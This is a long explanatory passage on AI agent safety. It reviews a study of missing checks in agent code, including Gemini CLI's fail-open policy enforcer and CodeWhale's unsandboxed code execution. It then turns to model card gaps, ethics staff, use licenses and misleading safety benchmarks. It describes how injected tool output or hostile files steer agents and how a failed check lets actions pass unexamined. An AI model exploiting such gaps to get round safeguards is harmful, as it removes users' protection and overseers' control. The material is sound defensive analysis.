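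The 5.3 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single unmet condition fails a site. The programs left 63 percent of all expected conditions unmet, though most of those were partly covered. If a call needs four conditions and each has an independent 37 percent chance of being met, it meets all four only about 2 percent of the time. The 63 percent figure therefore makes a very low share of complete contracts almost inevitable, so the 5.3 percent figure adds little new evidence.

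The reliability of these numbers depends on the expected contracts, which language models wrote. All four agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Three of the study's researchers reviewed the work, making 17,428 judgments. Two labeled items independently, and the third settled 604 disagreements. They did not have access to the code either when they judged the expected conditions.

The researchers report very high agreement between the reviewers, but the score depends heavily on the formula. Both of the scores they give have the same form:

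score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each approve 95 percent of items and agree on 94 percent, Cohen's kappa, the more common score, is 0.37, while Gwet's AC1, which the researchers prefer, is 0.93. The scores differ because kappa estimates chance agreement at 90.5 percent (0.95² + 0.05²) and AC1 estimates it at 9.5 percent (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). In the study, AC1 was 0.95 and kappa was 0.60 for the expected conditions. They were 0.92 and 0.33 for whether the first agent had kept coding details out of its descriptions. The reviewers agreed that nearly all of the AI's work was acceptable, but agreed much less about which items were not.

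The first agent saw the code, so existing checks might have shaped its description. This seems to have had little effect, since leaving out the 48 descriptions that reviewers flagged for this problem changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point. A bigger concern is that a model told to look for possible failures will find many, and may list more checks than a sensible developer would. Requiring a concrete failure limits this but doesn't rule it out, and the reviewers had some interest in a striking result. The researchers' later tests on running programs are a better guide to how many of the missing checks matter.

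### Ten recurring gaps

Weng and colleagues sorted 1,685 of the 1,697 unmet conditions into ten patterns, each found in at least 12 of the 40 systems.

| Pattern | Example | Unmet conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | Continue sends a prompt without checking it | 330 |
| Too much authority | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans | 90 |
| Underspecified prompt | CodeWhale doesn't tell a model to treat the user's request as data | 242 |
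| Faulty request assembly | PentAGI pastes raw tool output into a prompt | 93 |
| Partial format check | STORM accepts an empty section for an article | 249 |
| Unchecked content | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty | 253 |
| Fail-open handling | JARVIS takes any answer without a "yes" as a no | 146 |
| Unvalidated action | Goose accepts the names of tools it didn't offer | 138 |
| Prompt-only check | Gemini CLI trusts the model's own report that nothing needs changing | 43 |
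| Path-dependent check | SWE-agent allows one action per reply, but enforces this for only one reply format | 101 |

Several of these are ordinary quality problems. An empty summary, for example, is annoying but rarely endangers anyone. Fail-open handling also has a broader meaning here than usual, because it includes any program that replaces an invalid answer with a default. In the JARVIS example, the default is to use no tool, which may well be the safer choice.

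STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate and expects an answer of "Yes" or "No" with a reason. If the request crashes, STORM rejects the topic, so the check fails closed. But if the model answers, STORM rejects the topic only if the answer begins with "No", so it treats a refusal in any other words as approval.

A few systems made the right decision but didn't apply it. Skyvern, which automates tasks in a web browser, has a policy engine that judges proposed actions. In the researchers' test, the engine denied a click every time, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. This is the closest real counterpart to Larkspur's unconnected ethics engine. A policy engine that only observes can be useful while developers tune its rules, as long as users know it isn't blocking anything.

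Checks that cover only some paths through the code are hard to spot because they work whenever someone tests the main path. After an earlier security flaw in gpt-researcher, its developers started cleaning the text shown in two parts of the interface but missed a third. Frameworks, the shared code from which many agents are built, have related problems. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) found that stop and approval functions in six widely used frameworks did not do what their names imply.

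### How many gaps lead to harm

The researchers then checked by hand, for all 1,697 unmet conditions, whether a bad reply could reach code that would act on it. They ruled out 83 percent. The largest group, 716 conditions, applied before there was any reply. Other checks caught the problem in 303 cases, and in 132 the worst result was a crash or poorer work.

That left 290 conditions at points where a bad reply could do harm. For 114 of them, adding the missing check would have stopped or narrowed the attack. These 114 came from 60 separate flaws, of which the researchers rated nine critical and 21 high on a standard severity scale. Weng and colleagues also write that almost none of the call sites are safe, but their own screening doesn't support a claim that strong, because a site can fail its contract without being dangerous.

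In practical tests, 38 of the 60 flaws caused trouble. Two of these needed no model, and the other 36 occurred with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some required no attacker. For instance, JARVIS chose a tool outside its list of candidates in all five runs because the model made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalog.

The results for the other 22 flaws are only mildly reassuring. In 15 of those cases, the model or a filter at the company serving it declined to produce the harmful content, but the agent's own code would have let it through. A user who switches to a more compliant model may therefore lose the protection even if the agent's code stays the same. The test covered a single model and up to ten versions of each attack, so it can't show how often any of these failures happen in daily use.

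The researchers wrote a small repair, between 1 and 366 lines of code, for each of the 38 flaws. Every repair stopped the original attack, and 35 also stopped a variant, but the researchers considered only 23 of the flaws completely closed. Some of the rest needed a judgment about meaning that a simple check can't make, and others relied on a sandbox without a firm boundary. Repairs that only labeled outside text as untrusted were unreliable. The researchers tested three of these with and without the label. In one, the label removed the harmful effect, in another it made no difference, and in the third there was no harmful effect even without the label.

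These results support checking replies in code, although the same team found the flaws, wrote the repairs and chose the attacks for testing them.

### Gemini CLI's policy enforcer

Gemini CLI has an optional policy enforcer with an especially clear fail-open defect. Weng and colleagues don't name the setting that turns it on, but their description fits the "context-aware security checker" in Gemini CLI's configuration guide. This feature is off by default and, according to the guide, uses a language model to write and enforce a security policy based on the user's request, as "an additional layer of protection against unintended actions".

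When the agent proposes an action, such as running a command, the enforcer sends the action and the policy to a model. The model is supposed to answer whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. If the request fails, or if the reply is empty or the program can't parse it, the enforcer returns "allow". If there is no policy for the tool, the enforcer has the model check the action against an empty policy. The function can return a verdict at six points, and five of them allow the action. Only a reply that the program can parse can lead to a denial.

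The developers apparently planned for broken checks elsewhere in the program, where two later guards block an action if a checker reports an error. But the enforcer catches its own errors and turns them into ordinary approvals, so the errors never reach these guards. Someone who reviewed only the guards would wrongly conclude that Gemini CLI fails closed.

This is a means-ends gap, since the enforcer runs and may work well whenever the model answers properly. A cryptographic proof that it had run would be accurate. But if the model gives a usable answer 99 times in 100, one action in 100 goes through unexamined. An attacker who can make the check fail doesn't need to get the model to approve an action.

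Nobody has published how often the check fails. Weng and colleagues found the defect by reading the code and don't report running the enforcer. Their practical tests excluded flaws that appear only after a user changes the default settings.

The fix is simple in principle. Weng and colleagues advise developers to make checks fail closed on every path. Here, the enforcer could return "ask the user" whenever it lacks a valid verdict. It could also report the error and let the later guards block the action. The drawback is that during an outage, users would have to approve every action themselves or wait.

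A more thorough repair would have ordinary code enforce the policy, as in the research that seems to have inspired the enforcer. The setting's internal name is enableConseca, and *Contextual Agent Security*, a Google research paper, proposes a framework called Conseca in which a model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it. Hidden instructions in an email can't change how code applies a fixed rule, but a model that enforces the policy can misread it, be misled or fail to answer.

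Google describes the feature modestly, and Gemini CLI asks users by default to confirm commands and file changes. The defect puts users at risk only if they turn the enforcer on and then approve actions automatically, trusting it to catch the bad ones. The setting's description omits what happens when the check fails, which Google could explain in one sentence.

No public reply from Google about this defect, and no fix for it, had been found by early December 2026, though either may exist. Weng and colleagues say they privately reported the 38 flaws they triggered, which do not include this one. The maintainers have repaired a similar weakness elsewhere. A third-party copy of the release notes, *gemini cli*, lists a change that makes certain restrictions fail closed when the program can't parse a command, even in the mode that otherwise approves everything automatically.

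Gemini CLI also has a separate safeguard that checks actions against fixed rules. Its documentation, *Policy engine*, warns that rules stored in a project's own folder currently have no effect, and that rules can "fail silently" if the name of a connected tool server contains an underscore. The first warning rightly labels an unfinished stub. The second is less satisfactory, because the program could detect such a name and refuse to start instead of relying on users to read the manual.

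Cisco AI Defense's *Gemini CLI*, a guide to connecting the agent to the company's guardrail, describes an add-on that users can set to fail "open" or "closed". By default, the add-on only observes, so it blocks nothing unless the user edits the settings file. The guide makes this clear.

### CodeWhale's "sandboxed" code

CodeWhale is a coding agent with about 41,000 stars. One of its features deliberately lets the model write Python code that the program then runs. The prompt text published with *codewhale-tui 0.8.59* tells the model about helper functions that a secondary agent can use "inside its Python code". CodeWhale's documentation describes the feature as "sandboxed", which would normally mean that the code can't reach the rest of the user's computer.

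Weng and colleagues found no sandbox in CodeWhale. The program searches each of the model's replies for a marker that introduces a block of code. If it finds one, it runs the code as a real process on the user's machine, without asking for approval. Files that CodeWhale reads can influence what the model writes, so a hostile file could in principle lead to a harmful command.

The word "sandboxed" implies a capability-bound limit, the strongest of the three levels of assurance. The program has a code check instead, which is weak because it covers only the form of the reply. A user might reasonably rely on that word and take the risk of opening an unfamiliar project with CodeWhale.

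The defect was harder to exploit than this description suggests. In ten attempts, the model never ran the attacker's code. Six replies lacked something CodeWhale needed to recognize the code, two were refusals, and one was off topic. In the remaining attempt, the model also refused, but its explanation mentioned the marker, and CodeWhale ran two fragments of that explanation as Python. This caused no harm, but a similar accident could happen to a user whom nobody is attacking.

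This is a policy-practice gap, but there is no evidence that the developers meant to mislead anyone. They may have used the word loosely to mean running code in a separate process, which is not the same as confining it.

A full repair would require the user's approval before running the code, confine the code in a real sandbox, and accept only a properly formed block. Weng and colleagues wrote patches for CodeWhale and the other flaws they triggered, and sent them privately to the maintainers. The original attack failed on the patched copy of CodeWhale. As with Gemini CLI, no public reply or released fix had turned up by early December 2026. Building a sandbox takes time, but the maintainers could remove the word "sandboxed" from the documentation immediately.

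## Ethics statements, model cards and use restrictions

Researchers could show that CodeWhale's documentation was wrong because "sandboxed" describes something they could look for in the code. Much of what developers write about safety is harder to disprove. If they write in a README that their project "believes in responsible AI", no test of the program could prove them wrong. Sentences like this appear in ethics statements, model cards, and the licenses and policies that restrict how people use a model.

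### What a model card should contain

Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019, and Hugging Face later adopted them for the models it hosts. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists what a full card covers: how the developers trained and evaluated the model, what it is for, where it fails, how to start using and cite it, and its environmental impact.

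The parts of a model card on uses, limitations and evaluation matter most for safety. A good card lists both the uses the developers intend and those they advise against. It also reports results separately for different groups of people or kinds of input, because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, if one email in twenty is Spanish and the rest are English, a model that sorts 98 percent of the English emails correctly but only 70 percent of the Spanish ones still scores about 97 percent overall.

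### Which sections developers leave empty

Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 (43 percent) had a model card, but these repositories accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect sections in the cards and found a training section in 74 percent, a limitations section in 17 percent and an evaluation section in 15 percent. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent of cards had a limitations section and 47 percent had an evaluation section.

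Later audits cover many more models. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 450,000 model cards from July 2024 and found that 14 percent mentioned risks. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) narrowed nearly three million public models to the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, then used a tool to convert the information on each model's page into a standard machine-readable list. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined only the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

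| Audit | Sample | What it looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | About 450,000 cards, 2024 | Any mention of risks | 14% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, 2026 | Safety-related keywords | 75.2% |

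The three broad audits differ too much in samples and methods to establish a trend, but they give no sign that disclosure has improved much since 2022. The 2026 sample even excludes the least-used models, whose cards are probably worse than average.

Erfan and colleagues also report that none of the 97,940 models had information about intended use, which can't be right. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 of 100 cards, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular ones. The tool probably failed to recognize such sections, so it may have missed some limitations too.

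The 75 percent figure for popular models, by contrast, is probably too high. The second most common category of keywords, found for 256 of the 500 models, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It is unlikely that half of these cards seriously discussed such weapons, so the search may have picked up unrelated uses of the words. Chae and colleagues also complain that safety sections often rely on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test.

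A card's risk section can also be uninformative. Rao and colleagues found that 96 percent of the cards that mentioned risks had copied the text from a set of 2,672 cards. If only those originals count, about 0.6 percent of all cards have a risk section written specifically for the model. Copying is reasonable when someone republishes the same model in another file format, but it is riskier after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), which can change how a model behaves. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study that found certain fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely to produce toxic content than the original models.

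### Missing safety documentation for agents

Documentation for agents has similar gaps. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 items in all, and found nothing for 135 of them (56 percent). Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Documentation for half of the agents mentioned a general safety framework, such as a company's policy on dangerous capabilities, but only five agents had any published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

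Most of these agents are commercial products. Twenty-three are fully closed, while seven have an open-source framework, including Gemini CLI and Browser Use. An agent qualified if it drew heavy public interest, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry or safety initiatives. The figures are therefore weak evidence about small volunteer projects, whose documentation could be better or worse.

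A guardrail can exist without being documented. Staufer and colleagues read what companies had published but did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Users of a closed agent can't easily check for undocumented guardrails themselves, but anyone can read the code of an open-source agent. The team that reviewed 157 agent projects found browser-use's tests for forbidden websites this way. A documented guardrail can also be unreliable. Gemini CLI's policy enforcer, for example, approves an action whenever its check fails.

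### Why developers leave risks out

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Some worked for companies or universities and others on their own, and most had fine-tuned existing models. Nine also let the researchers analyze their documentation.

Several developers doubted that anyone read the sections on risk. One team removed material from its training data when the owners objected, tested the model for offensive output and documented both. Users told the team that this documentation was good but unnecessary. Another developer said that his models' users skipped the documentation and asked him questions on Discord.

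Others wrote about whatever was easy to measure. One said he would choose "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". Another reported a test for bias in face recognition because it was simple to run and other developers used it. He left out hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) because he rarely saw companies test for them. Some participants considered bias and toxicity too subjective to measure, but Tang and colleagues disagree and point to research that has measured both across cultures.

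Openness can also work against developers, since a detailed description of the training data might reveal copyrighted material or help a competitor. One developer asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Another, at a startup, said measuring hallucinations or bias was probably possible, but the company had put efficiency first.

Developers also disagreed about who was responsible for addressing bias. Some assumed that the makers of the original model or dataset had dealt with it, while others left testing to whoever deployed the model. One team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card to make clear that the team accepted no liability.

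The interviewees volunteered for a study about documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do. Seventeen interviews are also too few to show how common each reason is. But the reasons fit the two causes of decoupling that Bromley and colleagues named, lack of will and lack of capacity. The startup had other priorities, while a university developer said that model builders often don't know where to start with safety testing.

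Writing time alone is a weak excuse for not publishing a model card. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes on average, and the models' weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. This suggests that a developer who wants more users has a reason to write a card. But 40 minutes is hardly enough to test a model's risks as well, and the experiment didn't show whether anyone used the models more safely.

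### Ethics staff without authority

Large companies can hire people to do this work, but that doesn't necessarily change their products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and used decoupling to explain what they heard. The companies had published principles and hired staff to apply them, but whether a product changed depended largely on whom the staff could persuade.

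Colleagues were usually friendly, but ethics workers lacked the authority to require changes. Product managers, who controlled time and money, resisted anything that might delay a launch. Companies also rewarded measurable results such as revenue and user numbers. One intern had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more money than restraining it, and never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and the intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers who spoke up felt they were risking their careers.

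Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics or responsible AI team at their company. This sample is tiny and informal. The main sample is also limited, because many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined, some citing confidentiality agreements.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 US professionals who had worked on AI ethics. These professionals were making progress in standardizing release procedures, documentation and technical tools, but these practices often didn't change product decisions. Their most successful arguments presented ethics as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, which left little room for other ethical concerns.

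Neither study covers volunteer projects, but some of the findings probably carry over. A volunteer who reports a safety problem in Larkspur still needs a maintainer to accept the fix. New features earn stars and downloads more visibly than prevented accidents do. A safeguard that depends on one enthusiast can also deteriorate when that person leaves, as may have happened to the ethics engine. Tang and colleagues describe the benefit of having such a person on one team, which documented its environmental impact systematically because a member took charge of it.

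Other findings apply less well to Larkspur, which has no investors waiting for a launch and no departments to reorganize. Volunteers rarely risk their salaries by speaking up, and anyone who disagrees with the maintainers can publish the objection or release a modified copy. But an ethics worker at a company is paid to raise problems, while in a volunteer project that may be nobody's job.

### Use restrictions and who can enforce them

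Standard open-source licenses let people use software for any purpose. Responsible AI licenses (RAILs) also let people copy and modify a model, but they forbid certain uses. The one released with Stable Diffusion, for example, prohibits using the model to exploit children, harass people or give medical advice. It also requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the restrictions. Some developers instead publish an acceptable use policy, a separate list of prohibited uses.

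Chae and colleagues found that only 21 percent of the 500 most downloaded models had such a policy, in the license or mentioned in the card. About 61 percent used permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0, which don't restrict what people use the model for.

Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19 percent of the sample, show how a usage policy can conflict with a license. Alibaba has a usage policy on its website, but the model cards don't mention it, and most of the models are licensed under Apache 2.0. People who download a model may never learn that the policy exists. Even if they do, the policy probably can't revoke the permission the license has already given them.

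Normally, only the developer who grants a license can enforce it. A woman whose face appears in a fake video usually can't sue under the model's license because she isn't a party to it, although other laws may help her. Chae and colleagues explain why even the developer may struggle to enforce it. Copyright may not protect a model's parameters, since it requires human authorship. US courts are often skeptical of terms that a website only links to and that users never clearly accepted. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer is unlikely to notice a violation.

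For these reasons, Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms should be able to remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. This could slow a model's spread but wouldn't erase copies people already have. Their argument relies on court rulings about ordinary software and websites. Those rulings point to likely difficulties with model licenses, but they don't show how often developers have tried to enforce one or succeeded.

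Many open-source developers doubt that they should restrict use. In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed members of an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. The members based their sense of responsibility largely on the freedom to run software for any purpose, and on beliefs that technology is neutral and its spread inevitable. The study distinguishes harm caused by how software is built from harm caused by how people use it. Public code helps outsiders find and fix faults in the software, but it also gives abusers a working tool.

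A developer in the study by Tang and colleagues said of misuse of a model: "I don't have any control over who is abusing it." Developers do largely lack control over copies already downloaded, but they still choose which features to build, which settings are on by default and whose questions to answer in the project's forum. If they condemn fake pornography in the README and then help a user make some, they have broken their own rule when they could easily have declined to help.

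### What a statement that binds nobody can do

Even an unenforceable statement may influence the people who work under it. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar roles for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They report that commitment from leaders and stated principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely.

The real difference may be smaller than a factor of 14 suggests. The researchers used logistic regression, which usually compares odds instead of probabilities. If 20 percent of managers follow a practice, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 14 gives 14 to 4, or about 78 percent, which is roughly four times as many managers. The survey also relied on people's accounts of their own work, and companies that already behave responsibly may be more likely to write principles down. Smith and colleagues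 conclude that costly measures such as audits need support from the organization.

A published statement also gives critics a standard to cite. Stable Diffusion's model card listed gore as misuse, which made it easier to point out that the safety filter did not screen for gore. CodeWhale's developers would have faced a weaker complaint if they had never used the word "sandboxed".

The main argument against such statements is that they can replace real work, as companies' unused executive incentive plans seem to have done. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, cite scholars with a similar worry about AI companies. Their study found 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" on OpenAI's website, but only seven used "ethics" or a related word in the text. An article can deal with ethics without using the word, so this is stronger evidence of loose labeling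 than of neglect.

Both arguments are plausible, and which one applies depends partly on the wording. Critics can use a statement only if it is specific enough that they can show the developers broke it. "We value fairness" reassures readers, but it is so vague that critics could hardly ever show a breach.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Two of the model cards that Tang and colleagues collected show the difference between a generic warning and a documented test. One warned that the model may "contain stereotypes", which is true of nearly every language model. The other described a test for bias, particularly by gender and race. The developers showed the model pictures of people and asked it to write a résumé, a dating profile or an account of a recent arrest for each person. A reader could repeat that test, or object that it left out older people.

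The same approach works for ethics statements. Suppose Larkspur's README contains this sentence:

> Larkspur is committed to acting ethically and keeping its users safe.

No reader could tell whether the developers had kept this promise. To fix it, they should first pick a particular harm, such as a payment the user didn't want. "Larkspur protects users from unwanted payments" is better, but it doesn't explain how, and it promises more than any program can deliver. The developers can instead describe what the program does, what happens if that fails, and what it doesn't cover. They should also name the evidence and commit to a response if the safeguard breaks:

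> Since version 2.1, Larkspur asks the user to confirm every payment and cancels the payment if the user doesn't answer. It does not review emails or file changes. Before each release, we run a public test that tries to make a payment without confirmation, and we do not release a version that fails. If we learn this safeguard has stopped working, we will say so at the top of this page within seven days.

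Users can check the first sentence by starting a one-dollar payment and ignoring the question. The second sentence is a warning not to rely on the safeguard when Larkspur edits their files. Anyone can look up the test results for a release and check the page's version history to see whether the developers posted a warning on time. The volunteers can still break their promises, but people can easily tell if they do.

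Precise wording doesn't make a claim true or important. Larkspur's original claim that an ethics engine reviews every action was also checkable, and anyone who read the main loop would have found it false. A promise can also be specific, true and nearly useless, like a chemical company's promise to use less office paper. The developers started with payments because a mistake there costs users money immediately. If Larkspur does harm more often by deleting files, they should start with a commitment about file deletion instead.

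## Safety benchmark scores and dashboards

Suppose Larkspur's developers replace their sentence about acting ethically with "Safety score: 93%". Most model cards have no evaluation section, so a project that publishes a score looks unusually careful. But readers may learn as little about safety from the score as they did from the old sentence, even if the developers calculated it correctly.

### How a safety score is made

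A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety score usually reaches a dashboard, a page that displays such results, in four steps:

1. Researchers collect test items, such as harmful requests that a model should refuse.
2. A program sends the items to the model, and a fixed rule or another language model grades the answers.
3. The developers combine the grades into one number, often by averaging them.
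4. The dashboard displays the number, perhaps with a rank or a color.

A failure at any of these steps can make the score a poor measure of safety. The first step fails if the test items don't resemble real attacks. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely heavily on words with obviously bad connotations, which real attackers tend to avoid. Models that refused nearly all the original requests refused far fewer when the wording was less obvious. A high score on such a test may show mainly that a model reacts to alarming words, as Larkspur's twenty-word engine does.

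At a strict similarity threshold, more than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests also nearly duplicate another. At a looser threshold, only about 11 percent are unique, compared with almost 94 percent of an equally large sample of school math problems. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so 520 refusals are much weaker evidence than they seem. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and so benefits if people distrust the free collections, but anyone can check the duplicates.

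The grading rule can also reward the wrong behavior. R-Judge, a benchmark for agents, has a model read records of what an agent did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would score if it ignored the records and always answered "unsafe". It would catch every unsafe record, so its recall would be 1. Its precision would be 0.527, the share of records that are unsafe:

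F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The useless program's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, would be only 0.5.

AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that attempts the task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the main comparison. But on R-Judge it labeled 96 percent of the harmless records unsafe, the worst result of the 18, so a dashboard could rank it first or last depending on which benchmark the dashboard used.

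Even a careful benchmark can give very different impressions of a model, depending on which score is reported. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lie under pressure. It gave each model a reason to state something false, then asked neutral questions to find out what the model believed. A statement that contradicted the belief counted as a lie, but an evasive answer did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of cases, which gives it an honesty score of about 73 percent. But no model in the main comparison was openly honest more than 46 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the honesty score might expect honest answers far more often than the model gave them.

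### How an average can hide a dangerous weakness

Larkspur's score of 93 percent could come from a test of 1,000 harmful tasks like this one, with invented figures:

| Harmful task | Number of tasks | Blocked | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending abusive email | 600 | 588 | 2% |
| Deleting files without permission | 250 | 240 | 4% |
| Revealing passwords | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| Paying fraudulent invoices | 50 | 10 | 80% |
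| All tasks | 1,000 | 933 | 6.7% |

Larkspur pays four out of five fraudulent invoices, but these make up only a twentieth of the test and barely affect the total. If the developers gave each category equal weight, the score would drop to 77 percent. If they instead added 1,000 more abusive-email tasks and Larkspur blocked 98 percent of them, the original score would rise to almost 96 percent without any change to the program.

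No set of weights suits everyone. A user who never lets Larkspur make payments can ignore the last category, but a small business may care about it more than the other three combined. The developers can avoid the problem by publishing the whole table, or at least the worst result next to the average.

The Cloud Security Alliance, which makes the public dashboard RiskRubric, reached a similar conclusion. According to its *RiskRubric Overview* (2025), the dashboard scores publicly available AI models every day on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The Alliance has since written that a single weighting for every kind of service is "increasingly difficult to justify". It also described a confidence index that shows users how much evidence supports a score. This is useful because a score of 93 percent deserves more trust if it comes from thousands of varied tests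 than if it comes from thirty.

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, takes a simpler approach on its AI Dashboard. Its Risk Index averages the results of six tests into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the tests, which cover help with dangerous biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behavior in two sets of text-based games. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 33.6.

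Readers can look up each of these tests, which makes the index far easier to question than an unexplained percentage. But because the index is a plain average, a model can offset worse results in biology by being less overconfident about exam questions, a trade that few people worried about biological weapons would accept.

Some scores are averaged again or used in a broader judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies, lists four benchmarks or groups of benchmarks among its indicators, including those of the Center for AI Safety. A weakness in one test can therefore affect a company's grade, where readers are even less likely to notice it. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) explains in a methodology chapter how it selected indicators, collected evidence and assigned grades.

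A published method also lets companies make specific objections. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes open-source work, because Mistral's customers decide how to deploy its models and can add their own controls. This is a fair objection to a grade that treats a downloadable model as a finished service, but a weaker one to grading what Mistral itself controls, such as which tests it runs before a release.

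### Percentages without a published method

A dashboard score is harder to criticize when nobody explains how it is calculated. Suppose Larkspur shows a gauge marked "Alignment: 97%" that moves slightly after every action, and the documentation doesn't say what it measures. The number could be the share of actions that the ethics engine approved, in which case an engine that approved everything would score 100 percent. It could be the language model's rating of its own conduct. It could also be a fixed number with a little random variation added to make the gauge look responsive.

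A programmer could find the line of code that sets the gauge, but other users may see the gauge move and believe that the program measures something. Users should disregard the gauge until the developers publish the test and the grading rule.

Short project descriptions often leave out information readers need to interpret a score. On GitLab, a site for sharing code, the listing for a test of an agent defense called C4 reports a "96.7% block rate". It gives more context than Larkspur's gauge, since it mentions 550 adversarial prompts, four defense systems and two language models. But it gives no false-alarm rate, and a defense that blocked every prompt, including harmless ones, would score 100 percent. The repository may contain that rate, and anyone considering the defense should look for it there.

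False alarms matter because models often get better at refusing harmful requests by refusing more of everything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. A dashboard that shows only refusals would rank the most cautious models first, including any that are too cautious to be useful.

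### The capability-correlation test

A score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general, without any work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to detect this. They studied 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. They compared the models' results on dozens of safety benchmarks with their general capability, in four steps:

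1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as math, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, giving more weight to benchmarks that better separated the models. A standard method called principal component analysis determined the weights.
3. They arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.
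4. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The value of ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed rankings.

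For chat models, the single capability score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability is hard to defend as a measure of something separate. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
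|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.332 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its restrictions | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.668 |
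| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

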